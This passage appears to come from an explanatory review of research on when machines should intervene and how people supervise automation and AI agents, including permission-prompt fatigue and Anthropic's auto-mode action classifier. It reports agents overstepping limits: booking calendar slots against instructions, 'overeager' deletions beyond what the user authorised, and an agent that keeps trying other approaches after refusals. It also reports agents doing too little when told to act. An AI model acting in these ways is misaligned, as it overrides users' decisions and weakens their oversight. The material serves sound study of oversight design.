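Eighty-three people each drove for 5 minutes without help, then for 10 minutes with the human-centred filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), and then for another 5 minutes without help. Everyone knew they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, but not whether they would. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

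| Measure in the middle session | Human-centred filter compared with last-resort filter | Human-centred filter compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute (leaving the track or colliding) | No significant difference | Significantly fewer |
| Collisions alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
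| Perceived smoothness | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Trust in the assistant | No significant difference | Significantly higher |

The human-centred filter changed the driver's inputs during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. Yet people felt more in control with the human-centred filter, probably because its changes were smaller (0.184 on average, compared with 0.305, on controls that run from −1 to 1). From the frequency of interventions alone, we would have expected the opposite. But the filters differed in timing, smoothness and the size of their corrections, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered most.

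Feeling in control is different from trusting the machine. A train passenger has no control over the train but may trust the driver completely. In this experiment, the researchers measured control by asking people whether they felt in control of the car and whether it sometimes did things they didn't want. They measured trust by asking whether people trusted the assistant to keep them safe and whether they worried that it would cause an accident. The gentler filter clearly improved people's sense of control, but its advantage in trust over the last-resort filter could be due to chance. With 29 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger, so the gentler filter could still have increased trust moderately.

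The higher trust with a filter than without one is also hard to interpret, because the people without a filter were rating an assistant that did nothing. They may have given low ratings only because they had crashed and seen no sign of help.

People rated the last-resort filter as significantly less predictable than no assistance. However, answers to the two questions behind this score were barely correlated, at about 0.1 (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between questions, was 0.175). One question asked whether the assistant's actions were predictable and the other whether they were sometimes surprising, and someone could answer yes to both. The result is therefore weak evidence that sudden corrections are less predictable.

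Oh and colleagues also looked for signs that people had come to depend on the filters. In the last session, when they drove without help, both filter groups got slower and had slightly longer lap times than the group that had never had a filter. The differences were not significant, but a filter that keeps people on the track may also stop them from learning where to brake.

### When an assistant does too much or too little

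With software assistants, the closest equivalent to force is how much the assistant does without asking. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that start work before the user requests it. Such an agent can suggest an action and wait for approval, or carry it out and report afterwards. It does too much if it acts when the user wanted a suggestion, and too little if it only suggests an action when the user has told it to go ahead.

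Thirty students and professionals read records of four imaginary weeks with an assistant. In one, a language student tells the assistant to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2, the assistant asks and then books the session. On Day 4, it books a free slot without asking. The assistant's results were correct in all four records, and only how closely it followed the user's instructions varied. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7.

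| Previous action | Next action | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| As instructed | As instructed | +0.17 |
| As instructed | Against instructions | −1.86 |
| Against instructions | As instructed | +1.27 |
| Against instructions | Against instructions | −0.44 |

When the assistant followed instructions, broke them and then followed them again, average trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. People rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71 out of 5), so they seem to have approved of it while doubting what the assistant would do next. One participant wrote that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

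These numbers don't show how long the damage lasts, because the assistant had only one chance to recover in that sequence. The survey also reminded people of their previous rating, which may have made them compare the assistant with its earlier behaviour more than they otherwise would have. And people read about a booking in someone else's calendar, so they might react differently to finding one in their own.

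People were more willing to accept an assistant that asked unnecessarily than one that acted without approval. The researchers had them choose between an assistant that followed instructions about whether to ask first but left out a detail, and one that ignored those instructions but did complete work. When the user had asked to approve everything, people chose the incomplete assistant that asked first in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead, they chose the incomplete assistant that acted in only 15.0% of comparisons. In the other 85%, they accepted an unnecessary question to get complete work.

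Part of this difference may come from the missing details. If an assistant asks first, the user can add a missing translation before an incomplete entry goes into the calendar. People may therefore have been avoiding incomplete entries as well as tolerating an unnecessary question. Their choice also doesn't measure trust, which fell under both kinds of mismatch. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that had asked twice after being told not to.

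Real AI agents often did too little. The researchers ran nine language models in simulated versions of these situations, with extended reasoning switched off. When the simulated user wanted the agents to act, they made no valid attempt in 77% of cases. Claude Opus 5, the best performer on most measures, made no valid attempt in 46%. Language models acting as judges still gave Opus 5 high trust ratings, although it went as far as the user wanted only 52% of the time. Designers who rely on such judges could overlook a problem that people would notice.

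The timing of help also mattered here. People would have accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with their current work, for example by using up an AI allowance they needed for a job application. They would have accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8% of cases, even if it needed correcting in the morning.

### Where the results may not carry over

In the alarm experiment, drivers distrusted correct alarms that came after they had braked. In the assistant experiment, people distrusted an assistant that made correct bookings without permission. Neither machine did what people expected, so it makes sense to ask people what they expect before deciding when a machine should step in. The racing experiment supports this idea less strongly. People felt more in control with the gentler filter and found the drive smoother and more satisfying, but they did not trust it significantly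 more than the sudden one.

The preference for doing too little probably depends on having time to ask. An unnecessary question about a calendar takes a few seconds to answer, and the user can delete an unwanted entry. A car that is about to leave the track can't wait for an answer, and doing too little would cause an accident. In the simulated self-driving car described earlier, misses damaged trust more than false alarms did.

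Gentle correction may not carry over to assistants either. A filter can press the brake a little harder than the driver does, but an assistant can't partly send an email. It can draft one for the user to review, but reviewing a draft takes more effort than letting a filter adjust the steering.

Cars that hold conversations with their drivers will combine these problems. A question about the roadworks ahead may help a driver prepare, but it also takes up some of the time they need to take over. Feng therefore argues that researchers can't assume the timing that works for a fixed warning will also work for a dialogue. Good route advice might also lead people to trust the car's driving, even though the two abilities are separate. Feng suggests testing this by varying the quality of the advice and the driving independently, then checking which one people rely on.

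## What happens when people are asked to step in too often?

Every request for a decision takes some of a supervisor's attention, even when it is well timed. When requests come too often, people may fall behind on the rest of the task, ignore the requests, or approve them without checking. Drone operators have done worse when prompts came too quickly, and users of AI coding agents often seem to approve requests without reading them.

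### Prompting drone operators to replan

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), each operator supervised a team of simulated drones and other unmanned vehicles. The vehicles searched for hidden targets, tracked them and, with the operator's permission, destroyed hostile ones. They followed the last plan the operator had approved while an automated planner looked for a better one. When it found one, a lit button and a sound prompted the operator to compare the two plans. These prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning raised operators' workload and made the whole team perform worse.

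Operators who followed the prompts had less work and better results than those who ignored them and replanned rapidly on their own. But operators chose whether to cooperate, so those who were already coping well may have found it easier to keep up. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, adds that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", so the plans caused some of the frustration.

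In a second experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or to switch the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, each with a different starting interval.

| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
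|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the interval | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Median interval over the session | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Average interval at the end | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |

(The intervals leave out sessions in which the operator switched the prompts off.)

Many operators kept the interval they started with. Those who changed it tended to lengthen the short intervals and shorten the long one, so some people felt they weren't hearing from the planner often enough. Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a reason.

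Operators whose prompts initially came every 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, even though they could slow the prompts down. The starting interval did not significantly affect how often operators opened the planner's proposals, so the extra prompts may have done harm by distracting people even when the operators did not act on them. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests treated 87 sessions by 29 people as if they came from 87 different people.

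In the second experiment, unlike the first, workload did not differ significantly between the starting intervals. Clare and colleagues attribute this to the dial, but every operator in that experiment had one, so there was no direct comparison with operators who lacked it. They asked operators about confidence and workload, but not about trust in the planner.

### Robots that ration their requests

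A robot can ask for help less often if it learns which requests are worth making. Jiang and colleagues compared their trained exploration robot with one that asked for help whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The trained robot made 10.7 requests on average, compared with 17.0 for the rule-based robot, and 63% of its requests succeeded, compared with 47%. On those averages, the trained robot made about 4 unsuccessful requests instead of 9, but only about one fewer successful request (7 instead of 8). People also reported less workload with the trained robot.

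During training, the robot gained between 6 and 11 points for a request that led to useful help and lost 1 point for one that led to useless help. This scoring gives little weight to the person's attention, because the robot can make several useless requests for each useful one and still gain points overall. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty, but the robot might then stay stuck for longer.

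In the grocery-shelf experiments, occasional requests for help with hard objects seemed to reassure people who doubted the robot, so asking as rarely as possible isn't necessarily best for trust either.

### Fifty prompts later

AI coding agents can ask for permission far more often than robots ask for help. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts in the company's coding agent present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

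Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how carefully people answer a coding agent's permission prompts. The testers worked on code with the agent and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

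Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

These figures cover only misses. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need to count how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

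The test setting could have made people more or less careful than usual. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more attentive. But they were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something, and they may have approved it without trusting the agent.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, and it promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. The numbers may still be right, but independent researchers should repeat the experiment.

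Fatigue probably explains only a small part of the failures. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved the dangerous command. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or may not have recognised the danger. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early 17% and the later 5% come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

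### Why people approve

Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. As in the earlier example of 1,000 robot actions, most actions are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If 1 in 100 commands were dangerous, refusing 3% would be more than enough to stop every dangerous one, provided people refused the right ones.

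The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and rejecting it is an easy way to change direction. A permission prompt may contain only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. The prompt does not display the code inside the script, so the user can't know what they are approving. The paper analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not explain enough. (Some reports involved both.)

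Many people try to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully.

Approval can therefore rise without any increase in trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving as other reasons for approving requests. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Someone who thinks refusing makes no difference has less reason to read the next prompt.

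*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

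Yu and colleagues think that habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, explains this pattern better than justified trust does. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since reviewers often comment on lines they want changed. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and the main agents all received updates during the period. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than more careful reading.

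### How approvals and interruptions can both rise

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, yet they also let it do more without asking. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, new users let the agent work without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach the higher figure at roughly 750 sessions.

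People who see no prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, which can make them interrupt more often. Suppose a new user refuses a prompt in 8 of every 100 turns and interrupts in another 5, while an experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts in 9. The experienced user interrupts more often but corrects the agent less, 9 times instead of 13.

Experienced users may also set the agent longer tasks. If an average turn grew from 10 actions to 20 while the share of turns interrupted rose from 5% to 9%, interruptions would fall from 5 to 4.5 per 1,000 actions. The two averages may also come partly from different sessions, because experienced users still keep the prompts on in many sessions.

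Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product. People who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

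### Checking without finding the error

People can check an agent's work a lot and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the check did not catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

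In the 71 tasks with a silent defect and usable results, people did at least one extra check in 65 but fixed the defect in only 28. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Many of the extra checks could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't realise what it meant.

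The time people spent on a task was a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference in checking time was probably smaller.

Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If the effect is real, people may be even less watchful in ordinary use. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of these tasks, and people using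 a more reliable agent would see far fewer failures to remind them to check.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though their confidence did not change significantly. They did not check more often, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

### A warning on most steps

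Reminders to check a system's work can also become too frequent. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimated how much each user trusted it and how much trust it deserved. It displayed a warning whenever the two estimates differed by more than a set amount, between 0.06 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the gap was large enough for a warning on 103 of the 144 steps (71.5%).

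When the chatbot judged that someone trusted it too much, it displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." The trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps (81%) where this warning was the only intervention, compared with 19 of 29 steps (66%) where trust seemed well calibrated and no warning appeared. These results give no sign that the warning made people reconsider.

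Some people may have become warier without affecting the estimate, which depended mostly on whether they accepted the chatbot's answer. Ding and colleagues also did not assign warnings at random, so they can't tell what people would have done without the warnings.

The warnings were so frequent partly because the starting values were poorly matched. The chatbot initially rated its own trustworthiness at 0.925, its score on a general knowledge test, while users' estimated trust started between 0.54 and 0.75. Every session therefore opened with a message encouraging the user to trust the chatbot more, before it had answered any questions. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would have limited warnings to about half of the steps.

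### Screening actions before asking a person

Designers can also reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions such as reading files or editing files inside the project go ahead without a check. A classifier checks most other actions in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, it examines the action again and reasons through the decision.

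Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old versions of some code, meaning only those on their own computer, and the agent might try to delete the shared copies too.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
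|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can cancel a block but can't add one, so it can only reduce false positives and increase misses. It cleared about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are overeager. On average, the first stage alone would block 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 overeager ones, while both stages together would block 40 and miss 1.7. The share of blocked actions that were overeager would rise from about 1% to 17%. The second stage would then be worthwhile unless a miss was more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. Failing to block the deletion of a company's only copy of its customer records could easily be that bad.

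The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it represents only about nine misses among 52 overeager actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

A needless block does little harm because the agent is told why it was blocked and usually finds another way to continue. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under the c/L rule, c is smaller when the classifier blocks an action than when it interrupts a person, so blocking is justified at a lower probability of harm.

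Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model that graded the sessions found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

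Systems can also ask less often by letting people set lasting limits. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which users could, for example, allow an agent to send emails only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. Later actions within those limits needed no new prompt, though a carelessly set limit would allow every action within it.
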